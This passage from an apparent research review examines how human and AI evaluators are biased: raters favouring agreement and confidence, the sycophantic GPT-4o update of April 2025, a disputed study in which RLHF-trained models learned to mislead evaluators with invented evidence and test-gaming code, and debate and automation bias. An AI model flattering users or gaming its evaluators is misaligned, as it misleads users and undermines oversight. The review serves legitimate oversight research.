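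Close comparisons are probably common when a question is hard. In another experiment, Sharma and colleagues wrote prompts in which a user states one of 266 misconceptions, then compared persuasive answers that agreed with the user to answers that corrected the mistake. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored the agreeing answer above a correction with no explanation 95% of the time, which may partly reflect a tendency to score fuller answers higher. It usually scored a correction that explained the mistake above the agreeing answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the agreeing answer higher 45% of the time.

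Crowdworkers also usually chose the explained correction, but did so less often as the misconceptions got harder. They had not stated the misconceptions themselves, and they could not look anything up. Some of those who chose the wrong answer may have shared the misconception, which would be confirmation bias, while others may have found the answer persuasive.

Recent work suggests that raters, on average, modestly prefer answers that agree with the user. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, point out that agreeing with a user is often right and becomes sycophancy only when the user's claim calls for correction. They used a language model to judge users' claims and rate how far each answer agreed with those claims in three sets of human comparisons: HH-RLHF, the Anthropic collection that Sharma and colleagues used; Chatbot Arena, from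 a website where people put questions to two models and vote for the better answer; and Community Alignment, in which raters from five countries choose among four answers.

The gap in the table is the percentage of comparisons in which the preferred answer was more agreeable, minus the percentage in which it was less agreeable.

| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap on valid factual claims | Gap on invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
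|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Raters chose the more agreeable of two answers about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. These figures don't account for other differences in quality. In HH-RLHF and Community Alignment, raters favoured agreement more on valid factual claims than on the invalid claims in the table, as they should. Chatbot Arena's voters favoured agreement most on the invalid claims, where it was most likely to be a mistake.

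To explain this, Shapira and colleagues conjecture that ratings favour agreement more strongly when the person who asked the question also judges the answers, because that person is more likely to hold the belief that the answers agree or disagree with. Chatbot Arena works this way. But the datasets differ in many other respects, including the questions people ask and the instructions they receive, so comparing them doesn't properly test the conjecture.

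Ratings that reward agreement only when the user is right could still mislead a reward model. Bhattacharjee and colleagues note that if most of the users' claims in a dataset are valid, the model may learn to score agreement highly in general.

Clear instructions may reduce raters' preference for agreement. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) describes raters who were told to focus on substance and who explained each choice in writing. Only 1.4% of their explanations mentioned sycophantic reasons and 5.9% mentioned style. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because people who favour an answer for agreeing with them will probably describe it as more correct or more helpful. Such explanations may also be unreliable, as were the memories of the pilots who recalled cues that had never appeared.

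### Confident and familiar answers

Features other than agreement can also influence raters. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) used hidden instructions to make models answer either cautiously or authoritatively. One group of crowdworkers rated the answers' overall quality, a second marked specific errors, and a third rated how assertive the answers were. Ratings of assertiveness and overall quality had a correlation of 0.68. This alone doesn't prove bias, because better answers may also sound more confident.

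The error marks are stronger evidence. Hosking and colleagues checked 300 answers themselves and found that crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and more of them in assertive answers. The crowdworkers also marked more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, whereas the researchers marked fewer. The researchers knew what they were testing, so their judgements are not a perfect standard, but the difference is in the direction one would expect if confidence makes a claim seem true.

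Asking raters to judge accuracy separately does not fully solve the problem. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed crowdworkers an answer to a different question. The instructions told them to judge facts independently of the question. They rightly marked the answer as irrelevant, but they also marked it as less factually accurate. Their poor overall impression of the answer had apparently affected their judgement of its facts.

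Hosking and colleagues also compared Llama 2, a model trained with RLHF, with Cohere's Command. At the same rated quality, Llama 2's answers were more assertive. They call this preliminary evidence that RLHF increases assertiveness more than quality. The evidence is weak because two companies built the models in different ways.

Other influences have little to do with an answer's content. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government website where people compare chatbots, warns that voters may favour an answer for its style, its opening words or the speed at which it appears. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) adds that raters under time pressure may rely on superficial features, and that forcing them to choose hides their uncertainty. Uncertain raters who choose at random weaken the signal without favouring either answer, but those who choose whichever answer sounds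 more confident add to the bias.

Raters may also favour text that seems familiar. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) reports that chatbots write less varied text than the models they started from, and cites a 2025 paper that traced this partly to human ratings and called the preference for familiar text "typicality bias". *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also attributes the loss of variety to both the ratings and the training algorithm.

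By the same mathematics, familiarity could narrow a chatbot's output. Suppose a model tells three equally good jokes 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, and raters give each joke a bonus of β times the logarithm of its probability. Training then raises each probability to the power 1 + *k*β and rescales the results so they sum to 100%. If *k*β is 2, the jokes then appear 78%, 17% and 5% of the time, even if no rater dislikes the third joke.

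However, a preference for familiar text isn't always a bias. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* also cites research showing that improbable text is often incoherent, so raters may be right to reject much of it. They make a mistake only when they choose the more familiar of two otherwise equally good answers, or let familiarity outweigh a real difference in quality. The paper's main finding, about AI judges, is that training after pretraining makes a model's own writing more predictable but hardly changes how much the model favours predictable writing when it judges other text.

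### Whether training makes wrong answers more convincing

If confident wrong answers get high scores, a chatbot could learn to write them. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with two small models, one that answered questions about long passages and one that wrote computer programs. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer or ten to judge a program. For the question-answering task, the researchers used two reward models, one trained on evaluators' judgements of similar answers and the other on Chatbot Arena votes.

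The table shows how often evaluators approved an output that was wrong.

| Task and reward | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The overall share of outputs that evaluators approved rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, although the models hardly became more accurate. The trained question-answering model invented more plausible evidence and contradicted itself less. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the simple tests evaluators tended to write.

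The programming result is weaker evidence about raters, because Wen and colleagues did not train that model on ratings. They rewarded it for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, as a rough imitation of how their evaluators worked. The question-answering task was also very hard to judge in three minutes. Before RLHF, evaluators were already wrong on 41 to 43% of the questions, close to the 50% they would have got wrong by guessing between the two options.

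Chandna, Fluri and Carroll raise a more serious objection in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They reviewed the study's code and found major bugs that they believe made the training unrealistic and encouraged the models to exploit the reward. When they fixed the bugs for one experiment, they found no evidence for the original claim. They do not dispute that optimising for human approval can create an incentive to mislead people. But the increases in the table are not reliable evidence that ordinary RLHF has this effect.

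### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, over 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

OpenAI first explained that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", as quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025). In a more detailed explanation published on 2 May, it said the update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone.

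One of the changes was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI still considers this signal useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something has gone wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

A small change in weighting could have this effect. Suppose the main signal scores an accurate answer 0.5 points above an agreeing one, while user feedback scores the agreeing answer 0.8 points above the accurate one. The accurate answer still scores higher overall if user feedback has 35% of the total weight, but the agreeing answer scores higher at 40%. These numbers are hypothetical because OpenAI's account does not include its actual weights, but they show how a signal that worked well in one mixture could cause trouble in another.

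Before release, OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update generally looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but they did not flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in its tone and style. The company also gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. OpenAI released the update because of these users' response, despite the testers' impressions, and later called this the wrong decision.

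The user test was a poor check on this fault. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) summarises experiments in which people rated sycophantic answers as higher in quality, considered sycophantic models less biased, and were more willing to use them again. If users' approval helps to make a model sycophantic, the result will tend to look like an improvement in a test that measures that approval. The discussion site would make a similar mistake if it tested its abuse model on labels from the annotators whose errors the model had learned.

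This episode is the clearest case of user ratings contributing to sycophancy in a widely used product, but it does not show how much they contributed. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not report a comparison that removed only the thumbs-up signal. It also found that memory of earlier conversations sometimes made the sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that this happened broadly.

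### Other causes of sycophancy

Some sycophancy appears before a model is trained on raters' comparisons of answers. Sharma and colleagues found it in Claude 2 at the start of reinforcement learning, so pretraining or instruction data had probably contributed. A model that learns to predict human conversation may learn that people often agree with an opinion someone has just stated. After pretraining alone, some larger models already side with the user on multiple-choice tests, while others do so hardly more often than chance.

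Instruction data can directly teach a model to defer to users if the example answers apologise whenever a user objects. People write some of these examples and existing models write others, so a sycophantic model could pass the habit on to a new one. The personality developers want a model to have may also matter. Ibrahim and co-workers, cited by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, found that training models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic.

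The effects of reinforcement learning are mixed. It made Claude 2 more likely to tailor its feedback to users' preferences and to repeat their mistakes. But when Sharma and colleagues instead used Claude 2's reward model to choose the best of up to 32 answers from an earlier model, the chosen answers were less likely to repeat users' mistakes. This fits the Bradley–Terry example, in which the direction of the effect depends on whether the bonus for agreement outweighs the difference in quality, and on how often the starting model agrees.

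A reward model may also rely on a feature more heavily than raters did. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) checks for this by changing one feature of an answer at a time and comparing how closely that feature tracks people's choices and the reward model's. Any extra reliance by the reward model would come from training, not from the raters.

Developers can also introduce the problem without human raters, by asking a language model to score answers against written criteria. Bhattacharjee and colleagues looked for values, such as empathy and social harmony, that were likely to make an AI judge reward sycophancy. A small model trained with criteria that emphasised these values agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than one trained with criteria that played them down. When values were chosen at random instead, emphasising them sometimes increased inappropriate agreement and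 sometimes reduced it.

In the same study, placing a matching profile of the user just before the question increased inappropriate agreement by 6.97 points across 14 models, with no further training. This increase is larger than the previous one, but the two figures come from different experiments and cannot be used to rank the causes. The causes can also interact, since a model may agree more when given a profile partly because earlier ratings rewarded it for matching users' views.

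There is no good estimate of how much sycophancy comes from rater bias, but the evidence supports a moderate role. Raters' average preference for agreement is too small to explain strong sycophancy by itself, and it cannot explain sycophancy that appears before anyone has rated an answer. But it can explain why RLHF often fails to remove sycophancy and sometimes makes it worse, especially when raters cannot easily tell which answer is right. To get a better estimate, researchers would need to train two copies of one model on the same pairs of answers, one with ratings from people who share the users' beliefs and the other with ratings from people who do not.

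## Evaluators who expect the model to be right

Evaluators who check a single well-known model usually expect it to be right, because it has a good record. This expectation can affect which questions they ask, which evidence they look for and when they stop checking. A rater who compares two chatbot answers may have no reason to expect either one to be right.

A model's good record is evidence, so it should have some effect on the evaluator's verdict. Suppose an evaluator knows that a model is right 75% of the time (odds of 3 to 1) and checks one of its answers against sources that each point to the truth 70% of the time. Each source that supports the answer multiplies the odds by 7/3, and each one that contradicts it divides them by 7/3. If the evaluator stops once they are at least 90% sure that the answer is right or wrong, they need two more supporting sources than contradicting ones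 to accept it, but four more contradicting sources than supporting ones to reject it. They will accept 18% of the model's wrong answers. This is not a bias, since 94% of the answers they accept are right.

If the evaluator shows confirmation bias by dismissing half of the contradicting sources as unreliable but none of the supporting ones, they accept 56% of wrong answers instead of 18%. An outdated expectation can also mislead an evaluator who reads the evidence fairly. If the model is right on only 40% of a new type of question, 22% of the answers a fair evaluator accepts will be wrong, although the evaluator thinks only about 6% are.

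An evaluator who asks a model to explain its answer will get reasons for that answer. Asking about the alternative, or repeating the question in a fresh conversation, gives the evaluator a better chance of finding a contradiction. A wrong answer often contains several true statements, so an evaluator who looks them up one by one can find a lot of apparent support for it.

### Questioning a model that is right three times in four

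In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested how well people could check a model they knew to be "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". In the first of two experiments, 192 people each answered four two-option questions, which covered contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. The researchers chose the questions so that the model answered exactly three of the four correctly. Participants gave a first answer with a probability, questioned the model and then answered again. They could not use outside sources, but the instructions suggested ways to find the model's mistakes, such as restarting the conversation to see whether it contradicted itself.

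Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by copying the model every time. The probability they gave to the model's answer rose from 0.53 to 0.81.

The researchers measured such changes in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, 75% has 1.10 and 90% has 2.20. Participants moved towards the model's answer by an average of 1.51 when it was right and 0.80 when it was wrong. A shift of 1.51 would take someone from 50% to 82%, while a shift of 0.80 would take them from 50% to 69%. Participants could therefore partly tell right answers from wrong ones, but talking to the model usually made its wrong answers seem more likely too.

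The estimate of 0.81 is the probability that corresponds to the average log-odds, which can differ from the average probability. It can therefore exceed the model's 75% accuracy without overconfidence. For example, someone who gives the model's answer a 95% probability on half the questions and 55% on the other half has an average of 75%, but their average log-odds correspond to 83%.

Participants would have scored higher if they had always copied the model. They were right on 72 of the 192 questions that the model got wrong, which gained them about 9 percentage points compared with copying it. But their overall accuracy implies that they missed about 103 of the 576 questions that the model got right, which lost them about 13 points.

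Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations in which participants did better than the model. In 20 of them, the model supported the right answer during the conversation, although it had given the wrong one in earlier testing. In 40 others, participants drew out contradictions or worked out the answer from what the model told them. The remaining 12 included cases where participants had entered the opposite of what they meant or had learned nothing useful. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) points out that research on oversight has paid little attention to whether people who reject a flawed answer have found its real flaw. In Recchia and colleagues' study, at least 32 of the 72 successes did not depend on finding a real flaw. Looking for contradictions would work less well on a model that was consistently wrong.

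### Arguments for both answers

Half of the participants first read arguments the model had written for each of the two options. Earlier research had found that considering the opposite can reduce confirmation bias. These participants moved towards the model's answer by 1.07 on average, compared with 1.60 for the others. They were also more accurate when the model was wrong, though the researchers had not planned this analysis.

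The arguments did not produce a clear overall gain. Participants who read them finished at 73% and the others at 69%, but the difference in improvement was small enough to be due to chance. The probabilities given by those who read the arguments were also less well calibrated, with an average Brier score of 0.376, compared with 0.329 for the others. The Brier score is based on the squared gap between each probability and the actual outcome, so lower scores are better.

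Recchia and colleagues explain that people who had not read the arguments were better calibrated than those who had because they trusted the model more and it was usually right. With a less reliable model, the same trust could have given them the worse score.

### Research that strengthens a wrong answer

The second experiment gave people internet access and more time. Its 106 freelancers each worked through 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they gave a probability, read GPT-4's answer and gave another probability. They gave a final probability after researching online for about 20 minutes. GPT-4's answers were again right 75% of the time. Half of the freelancers also received research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

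On average, the research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, though the increase was larger when it was right. This also happened in a later wave of participants who could earn $15 for each correct answer. The research questions did not improve final accuracy, which was 73% with them and 74% without.

Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise in confidence to confirmation bias. They suggest that people may have trusted GPT-4's conclusion more whenever they found support for any of its claims. Some of the research questions could have encouraged this. In one task, people had to choose the better of two Lojban translations of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry", which differed by a single word. Two of GPT-4's six research questions were about wording that both translations shared. Looking up that wording could confirm GPT-4's explanation without showing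 which translation was right.

Another possible explanation is that the sources non-experts find on hard questions support the same wrong answers the model gives. Ten other people researched the questions without seeing GPT-4's answers and were right only 73% of the time. However, two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 freelancers, so good evidence must have been available for most questions. This makes confirmation bias more plausible. A stronger test would compare how confident people became in the same wrong answers, depending on whether they had seen GPT-4 give those answers. The group of ten is too small for that, and the researchers did not assign people to it at random.

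### Bowman's more hopeful result

In 2022 Samuel Bowman and colleagues reported that people working with a language model answered questions better than either people or the model alone. The questions came from MMLU, which tests factual knowledge, and QuALITY, which tests understanding of long passages. The researchers suggested that people had succeeded partly by cross-examining the model.

Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that people did worse on MMLU when their conversations were longer. People sent an average of 4.5 messages on questions they got right and 5.6 on those they got wrong. In a second dataset, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. The number of messages made no clear difference on QuALITY.

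They think people may have answered MMLU questions themselves when they knew the answer and deferred to the model when they didn't. This strategy can score higher than either the person or the model alone, even if the person can't judge the model's arguments. If a person knows the answer to 40% of the questions, and the model is right on 65% of the rest, the pair will score 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.65 = 79%. But the advantage shrinks as the model improves. With a model that is right 95% of the time, the pair would score 97%, only two points more than the model alone.

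The reanalysis weakens the case that cross-examination explains Bowman's result on MMLU, but it does not show that cross-examination makes people less accurate. Hard questions probably cause both longer conversations and more mistakes, so the same pattern could appear even if each extra message helped.

### Reasonable deference and useful evaluation

As the moderator example showed, a person who knows only the average accuracies should defer to whichever party is more accurate. In the first experiment, participants started at 55% accuracy and the model at 75%, so most of their movement towards the model was reasonable. The second experiment gives stronger evidence of bias, because research increased people's confidence in wrong answers, though misleading sources may explain some of this.

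However, deference that is reasonable when answering a question can be useless when evaluating a model. An evaluator who approves every answer will be right 75% of the time but will report that the model never makes a mistake. Participants in the first experiment would have scored higher by copying the model, but they found 72 of its 192 errors, which is more useful to a developer than finding none.

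Hiding the model's answer may not remove its influence, because evaluators can sometimes guess it. Recchia and colleagues give the example of someone checking whether a powerful model is truthful when it claims to share human goals. The evaluator knows what the model claims and may be inclined to believe it because the model is usually right about other things.

### Whether debate helps human judges

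In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a more structured use of opposing arguments called debate, in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a judge decides between them. They hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than exposing a lie. Researchers often compare debate with a single AI adviser that argues for an assigned answer, which is correct half of the time.

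*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics judged factual claims about it. AI debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while with a single AI adviser it went from 61.4% to 60.0%. Debate's advantage over the single adviser was about 15 percentage points for people with mainstream views but only 4.7 for sceptics. The paper's text describes the smaller difference as possibly due to chance, although a figure caption reports it as significant.

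The results for the single adviser show how it affected judges:

| Judge's first answer | Adviser argued for | Judges right afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right answer | 89.6% |
| Right | Wrong answer | 49.3% |
| Wrong | Right answer | 74.7% |
| Wrong | Wrong answer | 18.9% |

Judges were more willing to change their minds when the adviser was right, but they still abandoned about half of their correct answers when a wrong adviser opposed them. When an adviser supported a judge's mistake, the judge corrected it only about one time in five. Debate always gave judges a case against their first answer, while a single adviser did so only about half of the time.

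A newer experiment also favours debate. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people about ten unfamiliar technologies and ensured that roughly half started with a false general belief about the topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after people read a debate, but went from 51.3% to 48.8% with a single adviser.

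The debate group's improvement is encouraging, but that group started ten points lower and had more room to improve. The percentages imply groups of about 92 and 80 people, so the nine-point gap between their final scores could easily be due to chance. Majority votes among judges who had read a debate reached 62.5%, but discussion among the judges added nothing.

Opposing arguments helped less in a study by Google DeepMind. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked people to check factual statements from Google's Gemini models, with an AI fact-checker to assist them. On the 280 statements about which the fact-checker was least confident, its verdict was right 60.5% of the time and unaided people were right 69.3% of the time. Different groups saw different parts of its output:

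- Search results and quotations from sources raised people's accuracy to 73.3%.
- Adding the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict helped people when it was right but misled them when it was wrong, with no clear overall gain.
- Showing two full cases, one for each verdict, neither helped nor misled people. Jain and colleagues suggest that they may simply have ignored both.

These benefits disappeared once the raters had gained practice. The sources no longer improved the raters' accuracy, and seeing the fact-checker's reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate than when they worked alone.

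Debate also favours whichever side presents its case more effectively. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026), 369 people read AI debates about who committed the crime in a detective story. Changing one side's style of argument moved verdicts 8.6 points towards that side, whether it was right or wrong. The researchers used only altered debates that had already swayed at least one AI judge, so the effect may be smaller in ordinary debates.

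People were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Anchoring could explain this, but so could differences between the stories, because there were only four and each had the same speaking order throughout.

Debate therefore seems to protect people from a single persuasive adviser that is often wrong. It is less clear that debate helps them find the occasional errors of a model that is usually right, since always following an adviser that is right half the time would score only 50%. In 2025 Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment in which a method like debate had helped human judges more than advice from a modern model that chose which answer to defend.

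### Developers who expect an improvement

Developers usually have more reason than crowdworkers to expect a good result, because they built the model. Google's course uses the term "experimenter's bias" for training a model until its results fit the developer's original hypothesis. Similar habits can affect how developers test a model.

Suppose a new version of the discussion site's chatbot is exactly as good as the old one, so each has a 50% chance of winning any test. A developer who expects the new version to win accepts a win but repeats the test after a loss, up to three tests in total. The developer will end up with a win 87.5% of the time (1 − 0.5³).

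A developer can also choose a favourable measure. Suppose the developer compares the two versions on five independent measures, each with a standard error of two points. If the versions are equally good, the best of the five results will still favour the new version by 2.3 points on average. The exaggeration is smaller if the measures rise and fall together, as measures of the same chatbot often do.

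Developers may also look for faults in a test only when its result disappoints them. If one test in ten has a fault that lowers the score by five points, and another one in ten has one that raises it by five, the errors cancel out on average. If developers fix only the faults that lower the score, the average score will be half a point too high.

These calculations show how large such distortions could be, but not how common they are. Checking a surprising result more carefully can be sensible, because a score far below expectations is more likely than an ordinary score to come from a faulty test. But evaluators are wrong to treat the good results they didn't check as equally reliable.

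It can be hard to tell bias in favour of a model from ordinary misjudgement. When OpenAI released the sycophantic GPT-4o update, it trusted users who liked the update over testers who were critical of it. The company's account does not establish whether it would still have trusted the users if they had been critical and the testers enthusiastic.

### A model's name

An evaluator's expectation may come from the name of the company that made a model. The strongest measurements of this effect come from language models used as judges. *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025) reports an experiment that attached true and false model names to the same texts. The name Claude raised scores and the name Gemini lowered them, whichever model had written the text. False names changed preference scores by up to 50 percentage points and quality ratings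 by up to 12.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) points out that this experiment used the names of real models, so it cannot separate a judge's preference for its own work from the effect of a model's reputation. Labels that don't name a company can also affect scores. In *Structured but Fragile* (2026), which tested language models on cybersecurity decisions, calling a strategy "optimal" raised an AI judge's score for it, and raised it more for a poor strategy than for the best one.

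People may react to model names as annotators did to party names and as Glickman and Sharot's participants did to the label "AI". But those experiments did not compare one AI company with another, so we cannot tell from them how large the effect would be.

Using a model's reputation is a mistake in a test meant to find out which model is better, although it is reasonable when someone must decide whether to rely on an answer they cannot check. Suppose two answers are equally good, but one company's name adds 0.4 to its answer's score in the Bradley–Terry formula. That answer will win about 60% of comparisons. If the company publishes that result, its reputation will grow, and future evaluators will have more reason to expect its model to win.

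### Model judges fitted to human verdicts

Developers often use a language model to judge answers because human evaluation is slow and expensive. They may choose or train the judge based on how often it agrees with people. As with the abuse classifier, a judge that shares people's mistakes can then score higher than one that is always right.

The results of Recchia and colleagues' first experiment can illustrate this. Participants accepted about 82% of the model's right answers and 62.5% of its wrong ones, counting undecided cases as rejections when the model was right and as acceptances when it was wrong. Suppose half of the wrong answers were convincing and people accepted 90% of those, but only 35% of the rest. Three possible judges would compare with the human verdicts as follows:

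| Judge | Model's errors found | Agreement with people | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts every answer | 0% | 77% | 0 |
| Rejects only the unconvincing wrong answers | 50% | 81% | 0.36 |
| Is always right | 100% | 71% | 0.20 |

Ranking judges by simple agreement with human labels puts the perfect judge last, below one that finds no errors. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, gives a low score to the judge that accepts everything. But the judge that misses every convincing mistake still scores higher on kappa than the perfect judge, because it has learned the pattern in people's errors.

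This example shows how a judge could inherit the habit, but the split between convincing and unconvincing answers is hypothetical. Researchers have measured the effect of names on AI judges, though its origin is uncertain. *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias* suggests that judges may have learned it from their training data or later tuning.

To measure how a prior belief affects an AI judge, Carro and colleagues instructed Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a false general belief about a topic. It answered 13.1% of specific questions correctly before a debate and 8.1% afterwards. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 3.5% to 20.2% under the same conditions, so judges differ in how far arguments can correct them. Because these beliefs came from the researchers' instructions, the results cannot show whether tuning on human verdicts would produce similar beliefs.

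Without such instructions, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though this could be due to chance. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reaches a more favourable conclusion about debate for judges that can see both the problem and the proposed answer.

A developer can find out whether a judge has learned to accept convincing mistakes by giving it answers that contain known errors.

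## Experiments on people who decide with an AI recommendation

Once an AI system is in use, people see its recommendation when deciding about a particular patient, applicant or post. Many of the most useful experiments on such decisions come from medicine, where researchers can test working professionals and often establish the right answer. These experiments measure automation bias in several ways, and these measures can give very different results for the same behaviour.

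### What agreement with the AI hides

The simplest measure is how often people's decisions match the AI's. Suppose a doctor is right on 80% of yes-or-no questions and an AI on 90%, and their errors are independent. They will agree 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of the time even if the doctor never sees the AI's answers.

A rate of agreement also doesn't show whether a person uses the AI well. In this example, the AI is right on 80 of 100 cases, and two doctors each accept its answer 80 times:

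| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Agreement with AI | Doctor's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor A | 72 of 80 | 8 of 20 | 80% | 84% |
| Doctor B | 64 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 80% | 68% |

Doctor A is more accurate than the AI. Doctor B accepts wrong answers as readily as right ones and ends up well below it.

Some researchers count a response as automation bias only if it matches an incorrect suggestion from the AI. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a study of trainee radiologists, uses this definition. This is better than counting all agreement with the AI, but people might have made some of the same mistakes without it.

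*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports an experiment in which nine readers examined 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in the arteries), once with an AI's markings and once without. For scans on which the AI had marked something harmless, the table gives the share of readings that did not rate the scan as unremarkable. Each group made 30 readings of these scans with the AI's markings and 30 without.

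| Readers | Without AI | With the false marking | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 37% | 77% | 40 points |
| Moderately experienced | 40% | 53% | 13 points |
| Very experienced | 37% | 37% | 0 points |

Counting every suspicious reading as automation bias would give the very experienced readers a rate of 37%, even though the AI made no difference to how often they gave such readings. The groups are small, so the percentages are rough.

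### Judgements before, after and without advice

Another method is to record each person's judgement before and after they see the advice. A consultation is called negative if the person changes a correct judgement to a wrong one after wrong advice, and positive if right advice leads them to correct a mistake.

The rate of negative consultations depends on what researchers divide by. A negative consultation can happen only when the person was right at first and the AI was wrong. If this occurs in 50 of 500 cases and the person switches to the AI's answer in 20 of them, the rate is 4% of all cases but 40% of the cases where one was possible. The first figure measures how often the AI causes this harm at its current error rate, and the second measures how easily it misleads people.

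Asking people for a first judgement may also change the behaviour under study. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, cite evidence that people rely on an AI more when they see its recommendation before forming a view. A before-and-after experiment could therefore underestimate the effect of a system that shows its answer straight away.

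A comparison with unaided people avoids this problem. Researchers give the same cases to people with and without the AI's recommendation, preferably choosing at random who sees it, and compare accuracy separately for cases where the AI is right and where it is wrong. This measures the recommendation's average harm and benefit, but it cannot identify which individuals the AI misled.

Many experiments have no unaided condition and compare only right advice with wrong advice. For equally difficult cases, that comparison adds two effects together:

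accuracy with right advice − accuracy with wrong advice = gain from right advice + loss from wrong advice

If people score 65% alone, 80% with correct advice and 20% with wrong advice, the gap between the last two scores is 60 points, but wrong advice lowers their score by only 45. The other 15 points are the gain from correct advice.

### Radiologists and mammograms

The best-known medical experiment has this limitation. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The radiologists gave each mammogram a BI-RADS category, a standard rating that helps doctors decide what to do next. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which made the system seem reliable. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

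The group sizes below come from *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from RSNA, the journal's publisher. The last column is the average of the two accuracy rates, weighted by the 28 correct and 12 incorrect suggestions.

| Radiologists | Number | Correct when suggestion was right | Correct when suggestion was wrong | Implied accuracy on all 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
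| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

Wrong suggestions clearly had a large effect, even on radiologists with more than 15 years of experience on average. But the fall from about 80% to 20% doesn't measure the effect of wrong suggestions alone, because nobody read these mammograms without suggestions. Correct suggestions may have raised the 80%, and the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions may have been harder to read than the other 28. A radiologist could also have rejected a wrong suggestion and then chosen a different wrong category.

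The inexperienced radiologists were especially likely to follow a suggested category that was too high. They averaged 4.0 on the measure of this tendency, compared with 2.4 for the moderately experienced group and 1.2 for the very experienced group. A category that is too high can send a healthy woman for further tests.

It is harder to say how many of these errors were automation bias as Jovchevski and colleagues define it, because their definition requires the contrary evidence to be accessible. The mammogram was on the screen, but some inexperienced radiologists may not have been able to read it correctly on their own.

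An AI can also mislead people by failing to flag something. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI had missed, their median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The study was small and deliberately included many errors, but it also tested readers without the AI, so the 32-point difference is better evidence of harm than the larger gap in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment.

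### Models with a built-in bias

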